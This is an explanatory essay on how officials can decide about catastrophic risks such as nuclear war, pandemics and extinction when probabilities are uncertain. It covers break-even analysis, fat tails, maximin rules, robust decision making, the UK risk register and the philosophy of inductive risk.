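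Researchers often put more work into estimating the risk (p) than the reduction a programme would achieve (r). Millett and Snyder-Beattie, for example, assessed a hypothetical $250 billion programme to prevent biological catastrophes. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that they estimated the risk in three ways, with results from 1.6 in a million to 2% a century. They used a single figure for the programme's effect, a 1% reduction. If the true reduction were 0.01%, each year of life saved would cost a hundred times as much. This neglect of r is understandable, because analysts can count laboratory accidents and false alarms but cannot count the catastrophes that a programme has prevented.

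### Break-even analysis in regulation

*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes how American regulators use break-even analysis, with simplified versions of real cases. One is a regulation to reduce rape in prisons at a cost of $470 million a year. The agency knew that at least 160,000 prison rapes took place each year, but not how many the regulation would prevent. It tentatively valued preventing one at $300,000 to $600,000. At those values, the regulation would break even if it prevented about 780 to 1,570 rapes a year, or 0.5% to 1% of the total. The agency thought the regulation was highly likely to prevent at least that many, so it went ahead.

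The method can also turn an abstract question about values into one that people can answer. The Justice Department wanted to require more space around toilets for people who use wheelchairs, but could not put a price on their independence or on sparing them humiliation. For one type of toilet room, the costs were $32.6 million a year more than the benefits it could price. The department expected people with disabilities to use these rooms 677 million times a year, so the requirement was justified if the extra space made each use worth about 5 cents more to them. For another type, which fewer people would use and which cost more to alter, each use had to be worth $2.20 more.

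Sunstein thinks break-even analysis works best when the agency can defend a lower or upper bound on the benefits, or can compare them with something it has already valued. Without either, he accepts that it mainly shows what information is missing. If a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion and a regulation to help prevent one costs $5 billion a year, the regulation breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of a crisis by half a percentage point. Regulators can easily calculate this threshold but may have no idea whether the regulation meets it.

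An agency can also misuse the method by focusing on the size of the disaster. In another of Sunstein's examples, airport scanners cost $900 million, and the agency argues that even a small chance of averting an attack justifies them because one attack could cost far more. If an attack would cost $100 billion, the scanners must lower its annual probability by at least 0.9 percentage points to be worth their cost. If the probability without them is only 0.5%, even perfect scanners could not do that.

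### What is a better estimate worth?

When the break-even probability is inside the plausible range, the official may want to pay for research before she decides. Suppose she thinks the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war is equally likely to be 2.5% or 0.1%, which gives a mean of 1.3%. The $10 billion measure saves an expected $13 billion, so without further information she should adopt it and gain $3 billion on average.

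Now suppose a study could establish which figure is right. If it is 2.5%, she adopts the measure and gains $15 billion. If it is 0.1%, she rejects the measure and avoids a net loss of $9 billion. Before she sees the result, her expected gain is $7.5 billion, compared with $3 billion without the study, so the study is worth up to $4.5 billion to her for that year's decision. A less reliable study would be worth less. The study would be worth nothing for the other two measures in the example, since she would adopt the $5 million measure and reject the $100 billion one whichever figure was right.

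Barrett and colleagues tested which inputs contributed most to the width of their results. These included the number of serious false alarms, how much time leaders have to decide, and how likely they are to launch. Estimates of nuclear terrorism varied enormously, but that uncertainty made little difference. The US military has not published its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so it could improve the false-alarm estimate with records it may already hold. But records can't show how a future president would respond to a convincing false alarm.

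Governments seem to have made little use of this kind of analysis. A separate RAND report found that the United States appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most risk assessments in nuclear arms control depend on intuition and experience. An official who has to act before better evidence is available may need a rule for deciding without a probability.

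### When the loss is enormous

The break-even probability falls as L rises, and people disagree far more about the value of humanity's survival than about the cost of a flood. The $100 billion measure failed when the loss was $100 trillion. The table shows how its break-even probability changes if the war would kill everyone, still assuming that the measure removes 1% of the risk:

| Loss counted | Value | Break-even probability per year |
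|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | $100 trillion | 10% |
| Richard Posner's minimum value for human extinction | $600 trillion | 1.7% |
| 8 billion people at $10 million each | $80,000 trillion | 0.0125% |
| 10¹⁶ future people at $10 million each | $10²³ | 1 in 10 billion |

Phillips-Robins cites the second figure, which the American judge Posner proposed, and warns that many other estimates are far higher. With 10¹⁶ future people, the measure passes at every probability in the published range. Nuclear war might well not cause extinction, but even if only one such war in a thousand did, the break-even probability would rise only to 1 in 10 million, a hundredth of the lowest probability in that range. The decision then depends on how the official values future people.

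Thorstad argues that such calculations greatly exaggerate the loss because they ignore all the other ways humanity could die out. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for another million years unless a biological catastrophe killed them. But many who worry about existential risk put the total risk at around 20% a century. If it stayed that high, humanity would on average survive only about four more centuries. Preventing one catastrophe would therefore save a much shorter future than the calculation assumes.

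On one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of the risk, their programme costs between $31 and $1,600 for each year of life it saves. Thorstad recalculates this as $12,500 to $625,000 if the total risk is 20% a century. For comparison, he puts the best global health programmes at about $100. The correction almost disappears if the total risk is 1% a century, and it would also be much smaller if the risk is high now but soon falls and stays low, as some longtermists expect. An official who wants to include future people in L therefore needs to estimate how dangerous the distant future will be, which is even harder than estimating the risk of war this year.

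### Weitzman's fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that expected losses from climate change might have no upper limit. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity and added a rough allowance for the greenhouse gases that warming could release from frozen soils. He arrived at what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" that a doubling of greenhouse gases might eventually have a 5% chance of warming the world by more than 10 degrees and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20.

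Weitzman was mainly interested in distributions with fat tails, in which the probability of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Share prices have fat tails. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the main US index between 1871 and 2021 was 50%, whereas under a normal distribution with the same mean and spread it would have been about 16%.

Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the distribution of outcomes makes its tails fatter. Suppose an analyst knows that outcomes follow a normal distribution but has to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. The true spread may be much wider than her estimate, and averaging over all the possible spreads gives a distribution with fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but they remain fat with any finite number of observations.

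The expected loss then depends on whether the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are. In one common version, the harm grows about a hundredfold each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. If each further fall is ten times less likely than the one before, it adds ten times as much to the expected loss as the one before did, and the total has no limit. If each is a thousand times less likely, it adds a tenth as much, and the total is finite.

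Weitzman showed that under his assumptions the total is infinite, a result that economists call the dismal theorem. In the break-even formula, L would be infinite and the break-even probability zero, so any measure that removed part of the risk would be worth any price. Weitzman did not recommend this, and proposed putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, as agencies do for avoiding one death. He acknowledged that the analysis would then depend critically on the value chosen.

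The economist William Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs very special assumptions. He pointed out that, besides fat tails, it requires the probability to fall more slowly than the harm rises, and the harm to be infinite when consumption reaches zero. A society that believed the harm was infinite would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

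Nordhaus also objected that the theorem contains no policies. An infinite expected loss is no guide to action if no available measure would prevent the worst outcomes. He suggested that analysts look at how the best policy changes as they include rarer events. Suppose planners keep buildings 100 metres from a geological fault to guard against a once-in-a-century earthquake. If including the once-in-10,000-years earthquake hardly changes that distance, they can safely ignore anything rarer. If the distance keeps growing as they include rarer earthquakes, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best policy exists.

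He found no evidence that climate change was this second kind of case. Evidence about past climates put a limit on how sensitive the climate could be, and the distribution of historical collapses in consumption did not have fat enough tails. The climate evidence does not fully answer Weitzman's argument that even if warming has a limit, nobody knows how much harm extreme warming would do. The economic record is also weak evidence about the end of civilisation, since it contains no such event. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities.

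The two economists were closer on practical matters than this dispute suggests. Nordhaus agreed that rare disasters can be extremely important and that analysts must take care to include them. Weitzman put a finite value on civilisation, which removes the infinity. But neither could say how large that value should be, and the break-even probability of an expensive measure depends on it.

### Could such sums justify anything?

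A large enough potential loss can make even drastic measures look worthwhile. Phillips-Robins discusses Posner's example of particle colliders such as RHIC. Dar's group put the upper bound on the risk at 2 in a billion a year. At that probability, Posner's value for extinction implies an expected loss of $1.2 million a year, which the benefits of the research might easily outweigh. If the calculation includes 10¹⁶ future people, the expected loss rises to $200 trillion a year, more than the whole world produces. By that estimate, governments should have banned the collider, and perhaps every other experiment that anyone could connect with the end of the world.

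Phillips-Robins calls this the problem of fanaticism, and he shows that it is hard to avoid. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one life for certain. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. Anyone who accepts enough such trades ends up preferring a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit. To avoid that conclusion, they have to refuse one of the trades, although each looks reasonable by itself.

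He argues that officials should become more sceptical as the claimed benefit grows. A programme may plausibly save ten lives, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the calculation. If the probability falls faster than the promised benefit rises, a larger promise has a lower expected value. He would also require officials to make a convincing case in words for any policy that depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. This would stop them from acting on an expected-value calculation alone, but they would still have to judge when a case is convincing.

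An official who uses enormous stakes to justify a drastic measure must also consider any extinction risk the measure creates. Once L is so large that the cost hardly matters, that risk matters as much as the risk the measure removes. A ban on colliders might delay a discovery that would help humanity survive some other danger. If the ban raised the probability of extinction by 3 in a billion a year while removing a risk of 2 in a billion, it would be a mistake however many future people the official counted. To know whether to impose it, she would have to compare two probabilities that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

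## What can be offered in place of a single probability?

A researcher who cannot give a sound probability can still give an official other information to base a decision on, such as the best and worst results of each option or the conditions in which a plan would fail. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) surveys several of these methods for US agencies. Farber complains that OMB's 2003 guidance treats unquantifiable risks as an afterthought. OMB suggested that agencies present scenarios, but gave little help with constructing them or making a decision afterwards.

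### Deciding from the best and worst cases

The simplest rule is maximin. The researcher describes the worst plausible outcome of each option, and the official chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government has to decide what to do about a line of research on dangerous viruses, and its advisers estimate the net benefits over ten years:

| Option | Best case | Worst case | Result with a weight of 0.7 on the worst case |
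|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the research | $20 billion | −$100 billion | −$64 billion |
| Allow it with stricter containment | $12 billion | −$30 billion | −$17.4 billion |
| Ban it | $0 | −$10 billion | −$7 billion |

Under maximin the government bans the research, because the worst outcome of a ban is a loss of $10 billion, perhaps from a natural outbreak that the research would have helped to control. The government does not have to estimate how likely an accident is. But it would still have to choose the ban if the research might bring a trillion dollars of benefits when contained, and the worst case of allowing it were only slightly worse than that of a ban.

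Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. A regulator who followed maximin would reject it. Maximin also gives no reason to prefer any policy if the worst case is the same under all of them, such as a severe pandemic that no policy rules out. The law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule question whether caution is especially rational when probabilities are unknown. In their view, an official could just as reasonably choose the option with the best possible outcome.

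Farber prefers a rule called α-maxmin, which takes account of both extremes. The official chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst case, and the best case gets the rest:

score = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

A weight of 1 gives the same answer as maximin. In the example, the ban comes first at any weight above 0.375, including the 0.7 used in the last column. Stricter containment comes first between about 0.10 and 0.375, and unrestricted research comes first below about 0.10. Two officials who favour weights of 0.5 and 0.9 would therefore both rank the ban first, so they do not need to agree on a weight in this case.

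The rule can also combine models that disagree. Farber supposes that one model of a decision gives an expected harm of $1 billion and another gives $10 billion, and that nobody knows how likely either model is to be right. If the official puts a weight of 0.7 on the worse model, the result is

0.7 × $10 billion + 0.3 × $1 billion = $7.3 billion

On that figure, spending $5 billion to prevent the harm would be worthwhile, and the same is true at any weight above about 0.44. Farber would first adjust each model's figure for the official's risk aversion, because the second model's results are also more widely spread.

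Farber wants elected or appointed officials to choose the weight, because it expresses how pessimistic the government should be, and scientists have no special authority on that. The officials would have to say which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and then how to balance the two. Farber thinks politicians and the public could understand these questions, and journalists and legislators could challenge the answers, which they can rarely do when analysts make the same value judgements inside a technical model.

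A weight of 0.7 for caution has a different justification from a 0.7 probability that the worse model is right, although the arithmetic is identical. An official can apply the same weight to floods and pandemics without claiming that their worst cases are equally likely, and OIRA could check that agencies were consistent. Anyone who believes that every choice implies a probability will still say that the official has supplied one.

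The disadvantage is that a fixed weight doesn't respond to evidence. Suppose new research makes the $10 billion model much less credible without refuting it. The result stays at $7.3 billion until somebody decides the model is no longer worth considering, and then it drops at once to $1 billion. Whoever selects the cases can therefore have more influence than the official who selects the weight. If an adviser persuades the official to consider a third model with an expected harm of $100 billion, the result at 0.7 rises to $70.3 billion. With only the first two models, no weight could have taken it above $10 billion. Deciding whether the third model is plausible enough to include is a judgement about likelihood, although a cruder one than a probability.

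Farber describes a variant that gives some weight to the better-understood outcomes between the extremes. This would limit the effect of a far-fetched worst case, but the researcher would have to supply probabilities for those middle outcomes.

### A set form for missing information

Farber does not expect any one of these rules to suit every decision, so he also wants agencies to explain what they don't know in a standard way. Legal Planet published the guidance that he drafted for OMB. An agency that could not quantify the likelihood of an outcome would have to provide:

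- a statement that nobody can quantify the likelihood with reasonable confidence;
- an explanation of why the outcome matters to the regulation;
- a summary of the credible scientific evidence;
- the agency's own evaluation of the possible effects, using methods that scientists generally accept.

An agency regulating virus research might write that it cannot say how often an altered virus would escape and spread, and that this matters because a pandemic would outweigh every other cost in its analysis. It would describe the accident records and the dispute over how well quarantine works, and say which view it found more convincing. OIRA's reviewers would at least see that the question was open, which an analysis that left out the pandemic would not show them.

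Farber took the form from the Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations; Incomplete or Unavailable Information* (1986), a White House rule for environmental impact statements. He expected agencies and courts to find it familiar, but that advantage is smaller now because the council rescinded its regulations in 2025.

The form does not settle the decision, since two agencies could complete it in the same words and make opposite choices. A reluctant agency could also fill it with stock phrases. *Confronting Uncertainty Under NEPA* (2009) suggests that when a project might carry a catastrophic risk, the agency should at least have other experts review its analysis, and ideally should obtain a risk assessment from an independent body. CERN's safety group was not independent in this sense, since one of its members had co-written the main paper the group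 relied on.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for officials who have a plan but no trustworthy forecast. Analysts use a computer model to run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different set of plausible assumptions. They then search the results statistically for conditions that the plan's failures share. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test the new version, which will have weaknesses of its own. Farber compares this to stress-testing, but notes that the analysts also try the plan in favourable futures and can compare many plans at once.

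The official ends up with a description of when the plan fails. She might learn, for example, that a flood barrier is adequate unless the sea rises by more than 1.2 metres and storms also become a fifth stronger. She can then ask what it would cost to guard against that combination.

In a 2010 study, Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. The plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than the agency expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. They then changed the plan so that the agency would monitor its supplies and invest more when it foresaw a shortage. This change alone reduced the number of futures in which the plan became very expensive. The plan did better still when the agency also expanded groundwater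 storage and recycling sooner, and invested further in efficiency and stormwater capture only when monitoring showed a need. The agency could see the advantages of acting early on storage and recycling without first settling how dry the climate would become.

But a plan that fails in fewer simulated futures is not necessarily less likely to fail, because its remaining failures may occur in the most likely futures. Anyone who compares plans by counting failures treats every future as equally likely, as Wigley and Raper did with the climate panel's scenarios.

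Lempert and colleagues studied the Port of Los Angeles, which had to decide whether to strengthen its terminals against extreme sea-level rise at their next upgrade. They first worked out the conditions in which early strengthening would be worth its cost. They then asked whether current science made those conditions likely enough to justify the investment, and found that early strengthening deserved serious consideration at only one of the four facilities. They still had to judge likelihood, but only for the futures that would change the decision. An official who calculates a break-even probability narrows the question in much the same way.

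The method depends on a reasonable model of the system. Engineers can model a water supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how civilisation might collapse or how people might lose control of an advanced AI. A danger the analysts never thought of will not appear in any of their futures. The Californian plan also worked well because droughts develop slowly enough for the agency to notice and respond, whereas a president may have only a few minutes to judge a missile warning.

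A government can instead start with the outcome it refuses to accept. Under a safe minimum standard, it rejects any option it knows to be dangerous, such as catching so many fish that the stock cannot recover. This is useful if scientists know roughly where the danger begins, but they often do not. Farber cites an estimate that early information about climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of the world's annual output. A related approach sets a maximum probability for the bad outcome, so it helps only if researchers can estimate that probability.

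### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for protecting against serious harm before anyone knows its probability. Cass Sunstein is one of its best-known critics, but he has proposed several versions for catastrophes, which Farber sets out in order of strictness. Under the mildest, regulators must consider even very unlikely catastrophes. Under a stronger version, they pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do with insurance. A household with a 1 in 300 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house has an expected annual loss of $1,000, but it might sensibly pay $1,300 a year for a policy. The right size for the margin depends on its price. Under the strictest version, regulators identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

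An analyst could follow the first two versions within an ordinary benefit-cost analysis, and a probability would help with both. The third is close to maximin, which Sunstein has more recently endorsed for some catastrophic risks, with limits to keep its use sensible.

Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle in general is that precautions carry risks too. Phillips-Robins applies this to catastrophes. Research on dangerous viruses might start a pandemic or help to stop one. Missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one. Advanced AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. A cautious official cannot tell from the principle whether to permit or ban them.

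Some defenders would apply the principle only under deep uncertainty, which would exclude the heart drug because the regulator knows the probability of harm. Phillips-Robins rejects this because he denies that policymakers ever face deep uncertainty. Even if they do, the original difficulty remains, since an official may be just as uncertain about the dangers of a ban.

Others would apply the principle only to threats above some level of plausibility. Phillips-Robins replies that the right level would differ from case to case. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk that a new pathogen escapes from a laboratory might not. Officials would need numbers to set these levels, and he thinks they might as well use those numbers for a benefit-cost analysis. He underestimates how much more precision a benefit-cost analysis needs than a threshold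 does. Experts who cannot say whether a risk is 0.1% or 5% may still agree that it is above a threshold of 0.001%.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrowed stricter conditions from John Rawls. Gardiner would use maximin only if nobody has reliable probabilities, if people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and if the other options could have unacceptable results. The heart drug fails the first two conditions, because its risk is known and people care about saving thousands of lives. A ban on a dangerous experiment might meet all three if few people needed the findings.

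Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, requires consistency, meaning that the principle must not recommend a precaution that the same version of it would forbid. If the evidence that a ban on virus research could lead to a catastrophe is as good as the evidence that the research could, the principle does not support the ban. In the most evenly balanced cases, this leaves the official without a recommendation.

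Phillips-Robins says that even when the danger is all on one side, the principle amounts to little more than "Do something!" A health ministry taking precautions against a pandemic still has to choose between vaccines, masks and laboratory inspections, and decide how much to spend. Sunstein's margin of safety helps somewhat with the amount, because the ministry can buy more protection where it is cheap. The choice between precautions depends mostly on how well each works.

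### Asking how vulnerable people are

A researcher can also set aside the list of threats and study what would make people unable to withstand them. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write existential risk as

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an eruption. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in human systems that make people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is how far the hazard can reach those weaknesses. Like Cremer and Kemp, Liu and colleagues think researchers concentrate too much on hazards that could kill everyone directly. They also worry about "boring apocalypses", in which ordinary failures of institutions and technology combine over a longer period with the same result.

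Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of the human condition, such as everyone living on one planet. Others exist because nobody acted or because somebody acted badly, and a few are deliberate. A government can do little about the first kind, but it can build a food reserve that it had neglected to build. Liu and colleagues also warn that a simple technical remedy, such as more vaccine production capacity, can give politicians an excuse to put off harder reforms.

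Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?* describes a United Nations report that uses the same ideas to select hazards for study. The report includes hazards that could set off a global catastrophe in combination with particular vulnerabilities and exposures, even if they could not kill everyone by themselves.

This approach makes some decisions possible without any likelihoods. An eruption, a nuclear war and an asteroid impact could all darken the sky and ruin harvests. If V is the chance that a country would then fail to feed its people, and the three events are rare enough for their probabilities to be added, the risk of famine is

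V × [P(eruption) + P(war) + P(impact)]

A food reserve that halves V halves the risk, whatever the three probabilities are. If a second design for the reserve costs the same but reduces V by only a quarter, the ministry can reject it without consulting a volcanologist.

The ministry has a harder choice between the reserve and a measure that addresses a different weakness. Suppose the reserve would lower V from 40% to 20%, and a medicines factory at the same price would lower the chance that a bacterial epidemic becomes a disaster from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that this disaster would be as bad as the famine. The reserve removes 20 percentage points and the factory only 5, so the factory is the better purchase only if an epidemic is more than four times as likely as a darkened sky. The ministry still has to judge how likely one event is relative to the other, but experts may be able to make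 that comparison even when they cannot estimate either probability by itself.

Liu and colleagues still think in terms of probability. They want to lower the overall probability of extinction or lasting damage, and they think that work on hazards alone addresses only part of it. Without some idea of which hazards are realistic, a survey of vulnerabilities would also never end, because any society is vulnerable to countless things that will never happen. For a few hazards, such as an asteroid big enough to kill everyone, a stronger society would hardly be safer, and the only useful measure would be to deflect the asteroid.

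### The UK's risk register

British officials had scored the likelihood of risks for years before the Covid-19 pandemic exposed the weaknesses of those scores. The government's internal National Security Risk Assessment covered about 130 risks in 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber attacks and severe space weather among extreme risks faced by UK*. The National Risk Register is the public version. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", score its likelihood and impact, and plot it on a grid.

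In the 2017 register, the government expected an outbreak of a new infectious disease to cause up to 100 deaths. By January 2023, Covid-19 had killed 211,000 people in the UK, as a peer pointed out in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He recalled that the official in charge of the assessment had said other governments regarded it as a gold standard. The government had ranked pandemics among its most serious risks for a decade, but it expected the pandemic to be influenza and badly underestimated what another virus could do.

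The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) criticised almost every part of this system. Officials looked only two years ahead, so they tended to miss rare events. A disaster with a 1% annual probability has about a 2% chance of happening within two years, but a 26% chance within 30. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The likelihoods could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for deliberate attacks, yet each risk had a definite place on the grid.

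Officials also averaged the impact scores for different kinds of harm, which John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, thought was not meaningful. For example, a disaster that scores 5 for deaths and 1 for each of three other harms averages 2, the same as one that scores 2 for all four.

Several witnesses wanted the government to start with the consequences of events. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman observed that very different events often have similar effects. A cyberattack and a solar storm can both cut off electricity, and a hospital needs a generator in either case. Kristen MacAskill proposed replacing the likelihood score with a score for how well the country could respond. A group that included the engineer Jim Hall suggested looking for the points in infrastructure networks where failure would cause the most disruption.

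The committee agreed that the government should move from forecasting separate risks towards general resilience, but it wanted officials to keep producing the risk assessment. It also described a failure that better scoring would not have prevented. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, whose organisers recommended a plan setting out who would do what. The committee found that the government had not properly implemented this recommendation before Covid-19 arrived.

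### What the government changed

By the 2023 debate, the government had created a head of resilience and a resilience directorate, revived a ministerial committee on the subject and promised an annual statement to Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). In the register it published that August, the government assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two and described the capabilities needed to respond to each risk.

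The 2023 register kept the grid, with five bands of likelihood from below 0.2% to above 25%. Its highest category for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so its worst-case pandemic, which would kill about 840,000 people, gets the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 1,500. The grid can help officials compare floods with train crashes, but it cannot distinguish a national disaster from a global catastrophe.

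In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on how well the country had prepared. Its chair, Heather Hallett, found that officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and had planned more for coping with a disease's effects than for stopping its spread. They had also paid too little attention to how one emergency could make another worse, and to the people who would suffer most. Coussins, who chaired a later Lords inquiry, says the report called the structures for emergency planning "labyrinthine in their complexity". Hallett recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk, including long-term ones, and take account of the country's capacity to respond, but she did not recommend abandoning likelihoods. She also wanted an independent statutory body to advise and report on preparedness.

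The government updated the register in January 2025 and published a separate analysis of slow-moving dangers, such as resistance to antibiotics, that July. In the autumn it ran another pandemic exercise, called Pegasus. In 2026 it began the "Be Ready" campaign, which encourages households to keep at least three days of supplies. But some people in Parliament still thought nobody independent was checking the government's work. In July 2026 a peer called for an outside body to monitor national preparedness, as Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill* records.

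On 16 November 2026 a new Lords committee, chaired by Coussins, reported that the UK was still underprepared. The committee found most resilience plans out of date and designed for one emergency at a time (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). Coussins gave the example of a cyberattack that cuts the power, which stops transport and then empties the shops (The National, 2026, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*). The Lords had made much the same complaint about planning for risks separately five years earlier.

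The new committee wanted a national resilience strategy within six months and a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience. It also proposed legally requiring public services and private companies to run regular stress tests, according to LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats such as cyberattacks*. The government said it was reviewing the recommendations. London Loves Business' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'* reports that the government defended its record by pointing to a large home defence exercise planned for 2027 and more than £1 billion of investment in pandemic security.

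Much of the committee's evidence was about weaknesses that officials can measure without forecasting. Nine companies supply 94.5% of the food sold in British shops, through 131 distribution hubs, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*. One of the two ships that BT relies on to repair undersea cables is usually unavailable, and the other is 35 years old. The country imports 80% of the active ingredient in its penicillin from China, and its last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. These facts are good reasons to look for remedies. But a minister who can afford only a factory or a new repair ship, not both, still has to judge whether China is more likely to stop exporting penicillin than somebody is to cut the cables.

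## Should an adviser answer the question or contest it?

An adviser who has a rough probability but doubts whether it will help must decide whether to supply it or contest the question. Suppose a health minister asks a virologist how likely an accident at a particular laboratory is to start a pandemic. The virologist could give her a range and leave the decision to her, or reply that she should ask whether the experiments are worth doing at all. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how much of such a decision belongs to the scientist. They disagree first about whether anyone can report even a probability without making a value judgement.

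### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

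Decision theory can make the point exact. Suppose the hypothesis is that a laboratory is safe, and p is the probability that it is true. Calling a dangerous laboratory safe causes a loss a, and calling a safe one dangerous causes a loss b. The scientist should accept the hypothesis only if

p > a / (a + b)

She needs to be more than 50% sure if the two mistakes are equally bad, but more than 99.9% sure if the first is a thousand times worse. She cannot learn from the accident records how much worse the first mistake is.

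In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to children and a vet might give to monkeys. Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that the batch contains no live virus, and the vet needs to be 80% sure of this and the doctor 99.9% sure. Declaring the batch safe would mislead the doctor, and declaring it unsafe would lead the vet to waste good vaccine. If the scientist reports the 95% probability instead, each of them can make the right decision.

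On this view, the virologist should give the minister a probability and say nothing about whether the risk is acceptable. But Jeffrey admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which nobody had, and that it would be hard to apply. He also noted that many statisticians thought no numerical probability could be justified in some cases. Unprecedented catastrophes are an obvious example, so his advice is hardest to follow for the risks officials most want quantified.

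Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His position is easier to defend if the 95% only states how confident the scientist is. She can then report it without claiming to have discovered anything, but she still has to decide whether she has thought hard enough to let a doctor rely on it.

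### From rat livers to climate reports

*Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (Douglas, 2007) shows that these judgements begin long before anyone calculates a probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers fed rats the toxic chemical dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while leaving them out may expose people to a carcinogen. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s found fewer cancers, and its results helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

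Scientists could try to carry their uncertainty about each slide through to the final result. Douglas replies that they often cannot estimate it. For example, researchers who study rare cancers rely on death certificates without knowing how often the certificates are wrong. Even when scientists can estimate the uncertainty, they have to judge whether that estimate is good enough, so they make the value judgement at an earlier step, where it is harder for outsiders to see. The dispute over laboratory accidents was similar. Fouchier counted only infections with viruses, while Lipsitch and Inglesby also counted infections with bacteria, and each choice made a different kind of mistake more likely.

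Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error, as everyone else must, and discuss their choices openly. In a 2009 book she added that values may help a scientist decide how much evidence to demand, but must not replace evidence. A virologist may therefore insist on strong proof before calling a laboratory safe, but may not raise his estimate of its risk because he wants it closed.

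The philosopher Gregor Betz argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) that scientists can still keep values out if they weaken their claims enough. He objects that both sides of the debate had assumed uncertainty must be expressed as a probability. A scientist who cannot defend a probability can give a range, an order of magnitude or only the direction of an effect. If she cannot defend even that, she can say that an outcome is consistent with current knowledge. Betz thinks she should keep weakening the claim until it is as certain as the statement that plutonium is toxic. His model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding and recommends a different kind of statement for each.

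His reason is that elected institutions should decide a society's goals and how much risk it takes, and a scientist who builds her own caution into her findings takes part of that decision away from them.

Following Betz, the virologist might tell the minister, "If this laboratory has accidents as often as the average one, and if the published models of spread are right, the risk is 0.01% to 0.1% a year." That statement is almost certainly true. But the minister will then ask whether the laboratory is average, which she cannot judge herself. She will guess unless the virologist gives his opinion, and if he gives it, he faces Douglas's problem again. Betz mentions critics who fear that such careful advice will be ignored or lead to worse decisions. He replies that they offer no detailed evidence, but accepts that somebody should investigate.

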